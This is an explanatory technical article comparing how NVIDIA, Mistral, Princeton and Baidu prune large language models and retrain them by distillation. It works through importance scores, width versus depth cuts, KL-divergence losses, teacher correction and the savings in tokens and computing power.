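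Pruning with masks is about five times slower than ordinary training, so Xia and colleagues used only 0.4 billion tokens for it. At the speed they report, that took roughly seven and a half hours on eight processors. Training the 2.7B model on 50 billion tokens afterwards would have taken about seven and a half days on sixteen. In a test with about 5 billion tokens in total, raising the pruning share from 0.4 to 1.6 billion improved the final perplexity from 7.32 to 7.08, but used nearly twice as much computing.

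Muralidharan and colleagues object that learned masks need gradients and a lot of data, which makes them unattractive for very large models. The data objection holds for the pruning step alone, since Minitron scores its parts with 1,024 samples, but not when the search for a shape is included. Mask training uses 0.4 billion tokens at five times the usual compute per token, equivalent to about 2 billion ordinary tokens, while NVIDIA used 27 billion to find its 8B shape. Xia and colleagues avoided the search by borrowing a shape, and NVIDIA could have done the same. Mask training also lets the remaining parts adapt while the others fade out. The memory needed for gradients is a more serious obstacle than the amount of data, and Xia and colleagues didn't try the method on any parent larger than 13B.

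### Ministral 3: simple statistics and a rotation

Mistral's procedure prunes whole layers first, then channels, then feed-forward neurons. It keeps 32 attention heads per layer in all three model sizes.

Mistral ranks layers by comparing the length (norm) of the vector leaving each layer with that of the vector entering it. The text of *Ministral 3* describes the score as the ratio of input to output, but the accompanying code divides output by input and keeps the layers with the highest values. The code makes more sense, because it keeps the layers that amplify their input most.

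The ratio measures how much a layer changes the length of its input, while NVIDIA's block importance measures how much the layer changes its direction. If a layer turns the numbers (3, 4) into (6, 8), the length doubles but the direction stays the same, so the ratio is 2 and block importance is 0. If a layer turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), the length stays at 5 but the direction changes, so the ratio is 1 and block importance is 0.04. Mistral describes its ratio as simpler than removing layers one by one and still a strong guide, but publishes no comparison between the two.

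Mistral reduces the 5,120 channels to 4,096 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most, rather than by picking which existing channels to keep. PCA produces new channels that are mixtures of the old ones, ordered by how much they vary, and Mistral keeps the first 4,096. Suppose two channels nearly always carry the same value. Deleting one would lose whatever later layers were taking from it. PCA would replace the pair with one channel for their sum and another for their difference, which can be dropped with little loss because it is almost always near zero.

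Mixing channels in this way rotates the space they span. Mistral gathers the activations at the normalisation steps of every layer, computes one rotation from all of them, and applies it to the entire network. The layers need to share a rotation because they all add to a common list, so each position must mean the same thing in every layer. Sheared-LLaMA shares its channel masks for the same reason. Going from 5,120 channels to 4,096 takes a table of about 21 million numbers. Multiplying the model's existing tables by this one produces smaller tables, so the finished model doesn't need to store the rotation.

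The feed-forward neurons in these models have a gate. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the channels, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiplies the results:

```
neuron output = SiLU(first weighted sum) x second weighted sum
importance    = average of |neuron output| over a large batch of text
```

Mistral keeps the neurons with the highest averages. Its score measures what a neuron passes on, whereas Minitron's uses a weighted sum from before the nonlinear step. A neuron with a large sum and a nearly closed gate would rank high on Minitron's score and low on Mistral's. Llama models have the same kind of gate, so the difference could matter for them too.

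Mistral cuts in three stages, repeating this process on the retrained model each time. The cut from 14B to 8B reduces the layers from 40 to 34, the channels from 5,120 to 4,096, and the feed-forward neurons from 16,384 to 14,336. The 3B model has 26 layers, with 3,072 channels and 9,216 neurons. NVIDIA had chosen the same channel and neuron counts for its width-pruned Llama.

### Counting the parameters

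The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that NVIDIA made show how differently a width cut and a depth cut reach the same size. Almost all the parameters are in three places:

```
attention, per layer      channels x 10,240
feed-forward, per layer   3 x channels x neurons
token tables              2 x 128,256 x channels
```

The 10,240 is the combined width of four tables used by the attention heads. The 32 heads each work with 128 numbers, for a total of 4,096. One table of that width produces the queries, which a token uses to look for relevant earlier tokens, and another carries the heads' output back to the channels. The remaining two tables produce the keys, which are matched against the queries, and the values, which are retrieved. These are each 1,024 wide because groups of four heads share keys and values. The input and output token tables each have one entry per channel for each of the 128,256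 tokens in the vocabulary. Layer normalisation adds only a few thousand parameters per layer.

After the width cut, each layer has 31.5 million attention parameters (3,072 × 10,240) and 84.9 million feed-forward parameters (3 × 3,072 × 9,216). The 32 layers total 3.72 billion parameters, and the token tables bring the model to 4.51 billion. The depth cut keeps the original 218.1 million parameters per layer but only 16 layers, which total 3.49 billion parameters, or 4.54 billion with the token tables.

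| | Llama 3.1 8B | Width cut | Depth cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Embedding channels | 4,096 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward neurons per layer | 14,336 | 9,216 | 14,336 |
| Attention parameters, all layers | 1.34 billion | 1.01 billion | 0.67 billion |
| Feed-forward parameters, all layers | 5.64 billion | 2.72 billion | 2.82 billion |
| Token tables | 1.05 billion | 0.79 billion | 1.05 billion |
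| Total | 8.03 billion | 4.51 billion | 4.54 billion |

These match the figures in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, which gives 4.5 billion for both models, with 3.7 billion outside the token tables for the width cut and 3.5 billion for the depth cut. (The paper's table of test results prints 3.7 billion for both, which must be a slip.)

The two models have nearly the same number of feed-forward parameters. They differ mainly in attention, where the width cut keeps about 50% more parameters than the depth cut. On one H100, NVIDIA measured 2.7 times the parent's throughput for the depth cut and 1.8 times for the width cut. The extra attention parameters probably help explain why the width cut is slower. The depth cut also has half the layers, so each token goes through half as many sequential steps.

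### Width against depth

NVIDIA first compared four ways of cutting its 15B parent to about 8B, with 1.8 billion tokens of retraining. The two distance columns show how far each pruned model's output probabilities were from the parent's.

| What they cut | Parameters | Distance before retraining | Distance after | Validation loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, neurons and channels | 7.74 billion | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
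| The same, plus 4 layers | 7.91 billion | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
| Heads and neurons only | not given | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| 16 layers | 9.39 billion | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |

Width pruning gave a lower loss than depth pruning, 2.049 against 2.155, which corresponds to perplexities of about 7.8 and 8.6. The depth-pruned model also had 1.65 billion more parameters, so the gap would presumably have been wider at equal size.

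A cut's results before retraining were a poor guide to its results afterward. Before retraining, cutting only heads and neurons looked best, and cutting channels as well looked clearly worse. After retraining, the order of the top three cuts was reversed. This happened within about 200 steps, which is why NVIDIA retrained every candidate in its shape search before comparing them.

In Muralidharan and colleagues' experiments, removing 16 layers was the worst option both before and after retraining. A mixed cut, which removed four layers and some width, started ahead of pure width pruning but fell behind after retraining. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's summary, which says that width pruning beats depth pruning only after some retraining.

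The paper doesn't explain the reversal. Removing channels may do a lot of immediate damage because it disturbs every layer at once, but the layers may adjust quickly because none of them has been removed.

The Llama experiment is a cleaner test, since both pruned models have 4.5 billion parameters. The width-pruned version had the lower loss throughout retraining. It scored 60.5 on MMLU, against 58.7 for the depth-pruned version, which also lost much more of its ability to solve arithmetic problems. NVIDIA recommends width pruning for parents of up to about 15 billion parameters, the largest size it had tested. Someone who cares mostly about speed could still reasonably choose depth pruning.

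### Cutting once or in stages

Removing channels may change the importance of those that remain, so a network can be pruned in several rounds, with the channels scored again before each one. Muralidharan and colleagues cut the 15B model from 6,144 channels to 4,096 in one, two or four rounds, and the number of rounds made no difference to the loss after retraining. The losses were 5.43, 5.55 and 5.24 before retraining, and all three were 1.92 after 1.8 billion tokens.

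One round of scoring was enough because retraining erased the small differences that extra rounds made. Retraining doesn't erase large differences, as the earlier test of scoring formulas showed. Scoring once with a sound formula apparently identifies most of the right parts, and the model can adapt to a few wrong choices near the cutoff.

NVIDIA got a better model by removing 16 layers at once and retraining on about 30 billion tokens than by removing them one at a time, with 1.8 billion tokens of retraining after each. This held even when NVIDIA increased the gradual version's retraining to 86 billion tokens. Cutting channels first and heads and neurons later also did worse than cutting all three together.

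Stages did help when the overall reduction was very large. Pruning a 15B model directly to 4B gave an MMLU score of 37.81, while going through a fully retrained 8B model gave 42.45. Both 4B models were retrained on 100 billion tokens, though that figure appears to exclude the tokens used to retrain the 8B model. The most likely explanation for the different results is the length of each stage. A couple of billion tokens is only enough for a rough repair, whereas 94 billion lets the model adapt to its new structure before the next cut. Mistral's three-stage procedure similarly includes a long retraining run after every cut.

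### Why NVIDIA removed neighbouring layers

To decide which 16 layers to cut from Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA measured the effect of removing every possible run of 16 consecutive layers, and also of removing the 16 layers that each did the least harm when removed alone. The first and last layers mattered most. Removing the individually chosen layers gave the lower validation loss, as expected, since NVIDIA had used that measure to choose them.

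NVIDIA then tried the same cuts on Winogrande, a test in which the model decides which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence. The model without the 16 individually chosen layers scored 50%, the same as random guessing. The model without layers 16 to 31 scored 59.5% and stayed ahead during retraining, so NVIDIA removed layers 16 to 31. Counting from one, as the paper's charts do, this leaves the first 15 layers and the last.

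*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* reports this but does not explain it. Part of the reason may be that validation loss is an average over all tokens, and many tokens are easy to predict from the few words before them. A model can therefore score fairly well even after losing the longer sequences of processing steps that link a gap to the right noun. Removing scattered layers could break many of these sequences, while removing a block leaves the early layers connected as before.

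It is unclear how widely this finding applies. Mistral ranks its layers individually and keeps the highest-ranked, so the layers it removes need not be adjacent. But it makes smaller cuts, removing 6 of 40 layers and then 8 of 34, and it retrains for much longer. Removing adjacent layers as a block may matter mainly when half the layers are removed at once.

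## How does retraining restore what the cut removed?

After pruning, each remaining neuron still applies the weights it had in the parent, although some of the channels it used are gone. Retraining on more text adjusts those weights until the remaining parts work together again. NVIDIA and Mistral do this by distillation, with the uncut parent as the teacher. Sheared-LLaMA, from Princeton, kept ordinary next-token training and changed the mix of text instead. Distillation has generally been better at recovering from a cut, but two studies from 2026 found cases where it did worse than ordinary training.

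### The distillation loss

Suppose a vocabulary had only three words and the text so far was "The cat slept on the". These are invented probabilities for the next word:

| | sofa | bed | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Pruned student | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

```
loss = sum over all words of  teacher x ln(teacher / student)
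     = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30)
     = 0.236 + 0.056 - 0.090
     = 0.202
```

This is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The training program averages it over every position in the text. The distances quoted earlier for the pruned versions of Nemotron-4 15B, such as the one that fell from 6.33 to 0.37, are values of this loss.

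Ordinary training uses only the word that came next in the text. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the student's probability for that word. If the word is "sofa", which the student gave a probability of 0.50, the loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. It would be the same however the student divided the other half of its probability between "bed" and "moon".

Ordinary training and distillation both push each word's logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the word that comes next in the text and 0 for all others. In distillation, the targets are the teacher's probabilities.

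| Push on each logit | sofa | bed | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, text continues with "sofa" | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Ordinary training, text continues with "bed" | −0.50 | +0.80 | −0.30 |
| Distillation | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

If the text continues with "sofa", ordinary training lowers the student's probabilities for both "bed" and "moon", even though its probability for "bed" is already too low. Distillation raises the probability of "bed" slightly and makes its largest correction by lowering that of "moon", where the student's error is greatest.

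If the passage appeared many times and ended in "sofa" 70% of the time, "bed" 25% and "moon" 5%, the pushes from ordinary training would average out to exactly the distillation row. Distillation gives that average from a single passage, so each token carries more information. This advantage depends on the teacher's probabilities being close to the real ones.

### Dropping the next-token loss

A developer can add the two losses together, but NVIDIA and Mistral both settled on the distillation loss, forward KL, alone. In experiments with the older Nemotron-3 8B, Muralidharan and colleagues got a validation loss of 2.117 with both losses and 2.107 with forward KL alone. Mistral tried different weightings of the two losses for Ministral 3 and also found forward KL alone worked best.

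The difference in NVIDIA's test was only about 1% in perplexity, which is better evidence that the ordinary loss is unnecessary than that it does harm. The teacher has already trained on trillions of tokens, so its probabilities probably contain most of what the actual next word could add, without the randomness of a single example. Dropping the ordinary loss also leaves one fewer setting to tune.

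The direction of the KL divergence mattered much more. Reverse KL swaps the roles of the two models, so it weights each word by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. In the example above, it is 0.325, with 0.54 from "moon" partly offset by the other two words. Reverse KL mainly penalises a student for giving probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher, so a student can reduce it by concentrating on a few likely ones.

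Forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to any word that the teacher gives substantial probability. That seems a better fit for a base model, which has to cover every plausible next word. When NVIDIA retrained a depth-pruned 8B model, the validation loss was 2.155 with forward KL and 2.665 with reverse KL.

NVIDIA also tried making the teacher's probabilities sharper or flatter before the comparison, and neither helped. Keeping only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens or fewer made the student significantly less accurate.

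### When matching intermediate states helps

A student can also learn to match the teacher's intermediate states, such as the channel values that leave a particular layer. A narrower student has fewer channels than its teacher, so NVIDIA trained an extra table that converts the student's list of channel values to the teacher's length. NVIDIA continually rescaled the loss on intermediate states so that it counted as much as the loss on the logits.

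Matching the teacher's internal states as well as its logits helped a little when NVIDIA had removed half the layers. With the logits alone, the 16-layer student reached a validation loss of 2.155. Also matching its third-from-last layer to the teacher's lowered the loss to 2.145, and adding the token embeddings lowered it to 2.141.

The result was sensitive to which layers were paired. Pairing the two models' final layers gave 2.180, worse than matching no layers. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute this to the last one or two layers of a language model being highly specialised. Pairing the student's last layer with one from the middle of the teacher gave 2.240.

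For a width-pruned 8B model, training the student to match the teacher's intermediate states as well as its logits made no real difference. After 18.9 billion tokens, the student scored 58.0 on MMLU with the extra loss and 58.3 without it. Continuing to 94 billion tokens with the logits alone raised the score to 62.8, so longer retraining mattered far more than the extra loss.

NVIDIA recommends matching intermediate states only after a large depth cut, and even then doing so improved perplexity by about 1.4%. A width-pruned student keeps the parent's sequence of layers, so each layer can keep doing roughly what it did before. A student with half the layers has to do the same work in fewer steps, and matching the teacher's intermediate states may help divide that work among the remaining layers.

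### Teacher correction

Distillation works less well when the retraining text differs from the text the teacher was trained on. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B were poor teachers on NVIDIA's own text, so NVIDIA first fine-tuned each uncut model on about 100 billion tokens of the text it planned to use for distillation. To keep the changes small, it set the peak learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a fifth of its value in the original training.

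In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, NVIDIA compares two runs of the 8B model cut from Mistral NeMo, one with the original teacher and one with the corrected teacher. The corrected teacher gave clearly better results, although the correction barely changed its own abilities. Its MMLU score rose from 69.0 to 70.1, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 65.1 to 62.3. The benefit therefore seems to come from a better fit to the text, not a more capable teacher.

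NVIDIA hypothesizes that tokens occur with different frequencies in the two collections of text. For example, brackets and indentation are common in computer code but rare in news articles. The experiment does not confirm this explanation, because fine-tuning would also help if the teacher knew too little about some of the topics in the new text.

NVIDIA then tried correcting the teacher during distillation instead of beforehand. It pruned the original Mistral NeMo and trained the student while continuing to fine-tune the teacher. The resulting student did as well as one pruned and distilled from a fully corrected teacher. This method avoids the wait for a separate training run and probably saves some computing, because the teacher has to process every batch anyway to produce its logits.

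Teacher correction adds substantially to the amount of training. It uses 100 billion tokens, which is more than the 94 billion NVIDIA used to retrain each 4B Llama model and about a quarter of the 380 billion it used for the 8B model from Mistral NeMo. NVIDIA suggests trying fewer tokens, or adjusting only a small part of the teacher, but has not reported results for either.

The choice of retraining text matters even when a developer has all the parent's data. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 15B in two phases, using a smaller, more carefully selected set of text in the second. When Muralidharan and colleagues pruned the first-phase model and retrained it on text from both phases, it scored 54.7 on MMLU after 113 billion tokens. When they pruned the finished model and retrained it on second-phase text alone, it scored 61.9 after 94 billion.

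### Separating the effects of pruning and distillation

NVIDIA ran a four-way test on the 8B model cut from Mistral NeMo to find out how much pruning and distillation each contribute:

| Starting parameters | Retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | Distillation |
| The parent's, with the parts to remove picked at random | Distillation |
| The parent's, with the parts to remove picked by importance score | Ordinary next-token loss |
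| The parent's, with the parts to remove picked by importance score | Distillation |

NVIDIA's training curves show that pruning gave a significantly better starting point than random parameters, and that distillation did better than ordinary training. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment on Qwen3-Next.

The version with random pruning tests whether choosing weights by importance score works better than inheriting an arbitrary set. NVIDIA's earlier comparison of scoring formulas suggests that the scores matter.

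### Cascade distillation

Cascade distillation is Mistral's name for its three-stage method, in which the 24B parent is always the teacher:

```
24B parent --> 14B -----> 8B ------> 3B       retrained on passages of up to 16,384 tokens
                |          |          |
                v          v          v
            final 14B   final 8B   final 3B   retrained on passages of up to 262,144 tokens
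```

After each cut, Mistral retrains the model on shorter passages. It then trains one copy on much longer passages to produce the released base model, and prunes another copy to begin making the next smaller model. The long-passage training therefore has no effect on the smaller models.

Mistral goes through the training text only once across the whole chain, starting each new model where the last one stopped. *Ministral 3* describes the process as continued training of the parent, with pruning along the way.

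If each model taught the next, the 3B model would learn from an 8B model that was itself an imperfect copy, and errors could build up. NVIDIA tested this when it made Minitron 4B by pruning its retrained 8B model. Pruning in stages had already given a better MMLU score than cutting the 15B parent in one go, but in the last stage the 15B parent was a better teacher than the 8B model. The best model to prune is therefore the nearest in size, because it needs the smallest cut, while the best teacher is the original parent, because its probabilities are more accurate.

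### Choosing a teacher

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Mistral compared two teachers for retraining the 14B model: its 24B parent and Mistral Medium 3, a larger and much more capable model. The parent gave better results across several benchmarks, even though retraining with Mistral Medium 3 used more computing.

Mistral describes this as a capacity gap, in which a student is too small to benefit from a much stronger teacher. The test doesn't rule out another explanation. The 14B model inherited its weights from Mistral Small 3.1, so its predictions probably started closer to that teacher's than to Mistral Medium's and needed to change less. Separating the two explanations would require distilling a student unrelated to either teacher.

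The capacity gap did not appear in post-training, which follows general training. At that stage, the Ministral 3 models benefited from learning to copy Mistral Medium's answers to instructions. A teacher that Mistral had also trained on human preferences always worked substantially better than one trained only on example answers. This advantage persisted after the students had their own preference training.

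Mistral also compared the base 24B model with its post-trained versions as teachers while retraining the 3B model on general text. The post-trained teachers produced a stronger 3B base model, with large gains in mathematics and code, small gains in tasks with images, and almost none on tests of knowledge such as MMLU.

Post-training mostly teaches a model to use what it knows, so a post-trained teacher would plausibly pass on problem-solving more than facts. This might also explain why Mistral's 3B base model scores 60.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while its 24B base parent scores 55.8. A student that learned only to copy the base parent's probabilities would be unlikely to beat it by that much.

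### Changing the mix of text

Xia and colleagues adjusted the mix of training text for Sheared-LLaMA with a method they call dynamic batch loading. A pruned model recovers faster on some kinds of text than on others, so keeping the original proportions wastes some of the training.

The method needs a reference loss for each kind of text, which is the loss that a model of the target size would be expected to reach. Raw losses would be misleading, because computer code is easier to predict than general web text even for a very good model. At regular intervals, the program measures the pruned model on 2 million held-out tokens of each kind and updates the proportions:

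```
gap       = current loss - reference loss   (or 0, if the model is already below the reference)
new share = old share x exp(gap)            (then scale all the shares so that they add up to 1)
```

Suppose the batches are half web text and half code. The model's loss is 0.3 above its reference on web text and has already reached the reference on code. Web text gets a weight of 0.5 × exp(0.3), or 0.675, and code stays at 0.5. Scaled to add up to 100%, the shares are 57% and 43%. If the gap is still 0.3 at the next check, web text rises to 65%. The shares keep moving until the gaps close or all the kinds of text are behind by the same amount.

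Xia and colleagues apply the rule while they learn which parts to prune, starting from the original proportions, and then carry the resulting proportions into the main retraining run. Developers who don't have a family of models like Llama 2 for estimating the reference losses can use the parent model's losses instead, although this did slightly worse, especially in mathematics and coding.

Dynamic batch loading adds little computation because it needs only an occasional measurement and no teacher. But the model does not learn more from each token, as it does with distillation. After 50 billion tokens, Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B scored 26.4 on MMLU, barely above guessing, while Llama 2 7B scored 46.6. Models of about 3B that other groups trained from scratch at the time did about as well as Sheared-LLaMA, scoring between 25.9 and 27.0. NVIDIA's 4B model also stayed near chance when pruned and retrained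 without a teacher.

Since one method changes the text and the other changes the loss, a developer could use both.

### When ordinary training did better

At the Chinese company Baidu, Yuan, Li and Xu (2026), in *Let the Data Decide*, compared the two losses on a model that had already recovered from pruning. They started with DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and cut it three times:

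| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Distillation tokens after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | none |
| First cut | 128 billion | 19 billion | 1 trillion |
| Second cut | 59 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion |
| Third cut | 24 billion | 4.5 billion | 200 billion |

They then trained two copies of the smallest model on the same 100 billion tokens, one with the ordinary loss and one with distillation from DeepSeek V3.1. Two-thirds of the text was mathematics and code. To save storage, they kept only the teacher's 256 most likely tokens at each position. At six bytes per entry, storing them for the whole run would take about 150 terabytes instead of tens of petabytes.

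| Test | Before | Ordinary loss | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.21 | 54.65 | 55.49 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 50.72 | 51.59 | 53.37 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 50.60 | 53.00 | 54.80 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 38.95 | 43.98 | 39.74 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 3.00 | 13.02 | 3.15 |
| MATH-500, at least one success in 16 attempts | 29.97 | 60.75 | 30.89 |

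Distillation was ahead on eight of the thirteen standard benchmarks, mostly by small margins, and the two averages were almost equal. The large differences were in mathematics, where distillation hardly improved the model. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the distilled model solved no problems in 128 attempts at each, while the other model solved 23% of them.

The table of pushes in the first example suggests why. Ordinary training gives the actual next token a target probability of 1, while distillation uses the teacher's probability as the target. In Baidu's text, that probability averaged about 64%. About 1% of the time, the actual next token was outside the teacher's top 256, and distillation trained the student to make it less likely.

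Small differences like these can matter a lot over a long solution. A model that picks an acceptable token 99% of the time produces 300 tokens without an error in 5% of attempts. At 99.5%, it succeeds in 22%.

When Baidu kept only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens instead of 256, the problem was reduced, and the distilled model's score for 16 attempts on MATH-500 rose from 30.89 to 56.06. This conflicts with NVIDIA's finding that keeping 100 tokens or fewer lowered accuracy, but NVIDIA was repairing a pruned model, while Baidu was improving one that already worked.

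That difference probably explains much of the disagreement about distillation as well. Baidu had already distilled its student on 200 billion tokens since the last cut, so the student may have had little left to learn from this sort of teacher. It could still learn from the text, particularly the worked mathematics that Baidu had added to the mix. The type of teacher may also have mattered, since Baidu used a base model and Mistral found that a post-trained teacher made the most difference in mathematics and code.

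Yuan and colleagues got better results by using the ordinary loss for mathematics and code and distillation for general text. This kept most of the ordinary loss's gains in mathematics and distillation's advantage on factual and common-sense questions. They also tried choosing the loss for each token, based on either how sure the teacher was or how much probability it gave the actual token. Both versions were more complicated and less reliable than choosing by subject, and neither consistently matched the better of the two single losses.

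### When the starting point was too weak

A much smaller experiment found that distillation can also do harm just after a cut. In *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), Yenugula, an independent researcher, cut Pythia 1.4B, an open research model, to the shape of Pythia 410M and compared two ways of preparing the pruned model before retraining.

The simpler version kept selected heads, neurons and channels, then multiplied the remaining weights by a constant to make up for the missing inputs. When half the inputs are removed, the constant is the square root of 2, about 1.41.

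The second version also compensated for the removed parts. For instance, if a deleted neuron's output was usually half that of a remaining neuron, the program could add half of the deleted neuron's contribution to the remaining neuron's weights. Yenugula did this for all the neurons and heads at once, using a standard least-squares fit on sample text.

| Starting point | Perplexity without a teacher | Perplexity with a teacher |
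|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93.9 | 103.5 |
| Compensated | 88.2 | 80.8 |

Lower perplexity is better, so distillation made the simple version worse and the compensated version better. Both effects appeared in all three runs, each with a different sample of text, although the harm to the simple version ranged from 5 to 17 points.

Yenugula retrained on only 30 million tokens, whereas NVIDIA's quickest tests used 1.8 billion. All the models in the table were still very poor compared with the original Pythia 410M, which has a perplexity of about 16. The simple version also chose which heads and neurons to keep by the size of their weights, a method that works badly for large language models. When Yenugula trained both versions on a billion tokens without a teacher, they performed equally well. The experiment is a reason to check the starting point before a very short retraining run, but it provides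 little evidence about runs a thousand times longer.

### Learning from the student's own text

NVIDIA, Mistral, Baidu and Yenugula all distilled on existing text, which researchers call off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position in it.

On-policy distillation could address the weakness in long mathematical solutions. A student trained only on finished solutions is rarely trained on what follows its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text itself, and it gets the teacher's probabilities at those points too. This is slower than training on existing text because the student has to produce the text one token at a time.

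On-policy distillation is also a poor way to begin, because a freshly pruned model writes mostly nonsense, and the teacher's probabilities for how nonsense continues are of little use. It is better to retrain the model on existing text first, then switch to its own writing once it can produce a coherent attempt at a problem.

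## How many fewer training tokens does it take?

Developers who prune and retrain a large model report using 5 to 40 times fewer training tokens than training a similar model from scratch would take, with one claim of up to 150 times fewer. The saving in computing power is smaller because distillation also has to run the teacher model. Neither saving counts the training of the original large model. A developer who trains a large model only to make a small one will usually use more computing power than if it had trained the small model directly.

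### The published claims

Each ratio in the table is the comparison model's training tokens divided by the tokens that went into retraining the derived model.

| Derived model | Retraining tokens | Comparison model | Its training tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B (2023) | 50 billion | OpenLLaMA 3B | 1 trillion | 20 |
| Minitron 8B (2024) | 94 billion | Nemotron-3 8B | 3.8 trillion | 40 |
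| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B (2024) | 380 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B (2024) | 94 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 160 (NVIDIA says 150) |
| Ministral 3 (2026) | 1 to 3 trillion | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 5 to 15 |
| Ministral 3 (2026) | 1 to 3 trillion | Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 12 to 36 |

Xia and colleagues also say that Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B needed only 3% of OpenLLaMA's budget of a trillion tokens, because it matched OpenLLaMA after about 31 billion. After 50 billion tokens, or 5% of that budget, it was slightly ahead, averaging 56.7 on eleven tests against 55.7 for the better of two OpenLLaMA versions. This is one of the fairer comparisons, because both models have 2.7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and the first OpenLLaMA version trained on RedPajama, the same public text that Xia and colleagues used.

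Nemotron-3 8B is about the same size as Minitron 8B, but it belongs to an older generation of NVIDIA models and scores lower on MMLU, 54.7 against 63.8. Much of Minitron's lead came from its parent's second training phase. The 8B model that NVIDIA pruned from the first-phase parent only matched Nemotron-3 8B's score, after training on 113 billion tokens. Nemotron-3 8B took about 34 times as many tokens to reach that score.

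The ratio also depends heavily on which model a developer picks for comparison. Muralidharan and colleagues list several other models of roughly the same size:

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | Ratio to Minitron 8B's 94 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 46 | 21 |
| Nemotron-3 8B | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 40 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 trillion | 64.1 | 85 |
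| Llama 3 8B | over 15 trillion | 65.3 | 160 |

Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B score about the same as Minitron 8B, so one could argue for a ratio well above 40, though their developers might have used more training tokens than they needed. Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, scored 57.5 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, after 1.4 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B scored 58.6 after 94 billion, a ratio of only 15. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Phi-2 scored 55 and Minitron 4B scored 24.1, so Minitron 4B would presumably have needed a good deal more training to catch up in arithmetic.

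Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B is close to Llama 3.1 8B in size and date, and it scored higher on MMLU, 69.5 against 65.3. It also had a stronger parent, the 12B Mistral NeMo, which scored 69.0. The claim for Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B is much weaker because it compares the model with its own parent, Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly twice as many parameters and a better MMLU score. The 160-fold figure compares the length of the retraining with that of the parent's training, and no one knows how many tokens a 4.5B model trained from scratch would have needed to match it.

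Neither count includes the roughly 100 billion tokens that *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* reports for teacher correction. Adding them lowers the ratio from 40 to 31 for the Mistral NeMo model and from 160 to 77 for the Llama model.

Ministral 3 has the closest rivals. Its 14B base model beat Qwen 3 14B on TriviaQA's factual questions (74.9 to 70.3) and on competition mathematics (67.6 to 62.0), but lost narrowly on three other tests. The 8B models were also close. *Ministral 3* does not give the token count for each size, so the range of 1 to 3 trillion is hard to interpret. Mistral made all three models in a single pass through its text, so the 3 trillion may be a running total that includes the tokens for the larger sizes.

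### From tokens to computing power

Training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Making a prediction takes 2, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4. A teacher only makes predictions, so it uses 2 operations per parameter for every token. At 6 operations per parameter, one training step of the 15.6B parent on roughly 4.5 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is close to the 4.4 × 10¹⁷ that Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA report.

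For Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B, the rule gives this estimate:

| Part | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 8.4 billion parameters × 380 billion tokens | 1.92 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 12.2 billion × 380 billion | 0.93 × 10²² |
| Teacher correction | 6 × 12.2 billion × 100 billion | 0.73 × 10²² |
| **Total** | | **about 3.6 × 10²²** |
| Llama 3.1 8B from scratch | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 72 × 10²² |

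A 40-fold saving in tokens therefore becomes roughly a 20-fold saving in computing power. This estimate is based on parameter and token counts and ignores how efficiently the hardware runs each kind of work. A developer can also run the teacher at lower numerical precision, which would use less computing power than the table suggests.

The same method gives about 0.9 × 10²² operations for Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, and more than half of them are for teacher correction. Training a 4.5B model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 46 times as many.

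The teacher's share grows as the student shrinks. If S is the student's parameter count and T the teacher's, then:

```
cost of a distilled token     6S + 2T          T
------------------------- =  --------  =  1 + ---
cost of an ordinary token       6S            3S
```

Training on a distilled token takes about 1.5 times as much computing power as training on an ordinary one for Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B, which has a 12.2B teacher. The ratio is 2.2 for Minitron 4B, with a 15.6B teacher, and 3.7 for the 3B Ministral model, with a 24B teacher. If distilling the Ministral model alone took 1 trillion tokens, it would have used one-fifteenth as many tokens as a 15-trillion-token run at the same size, but about a quarter of the computing power.

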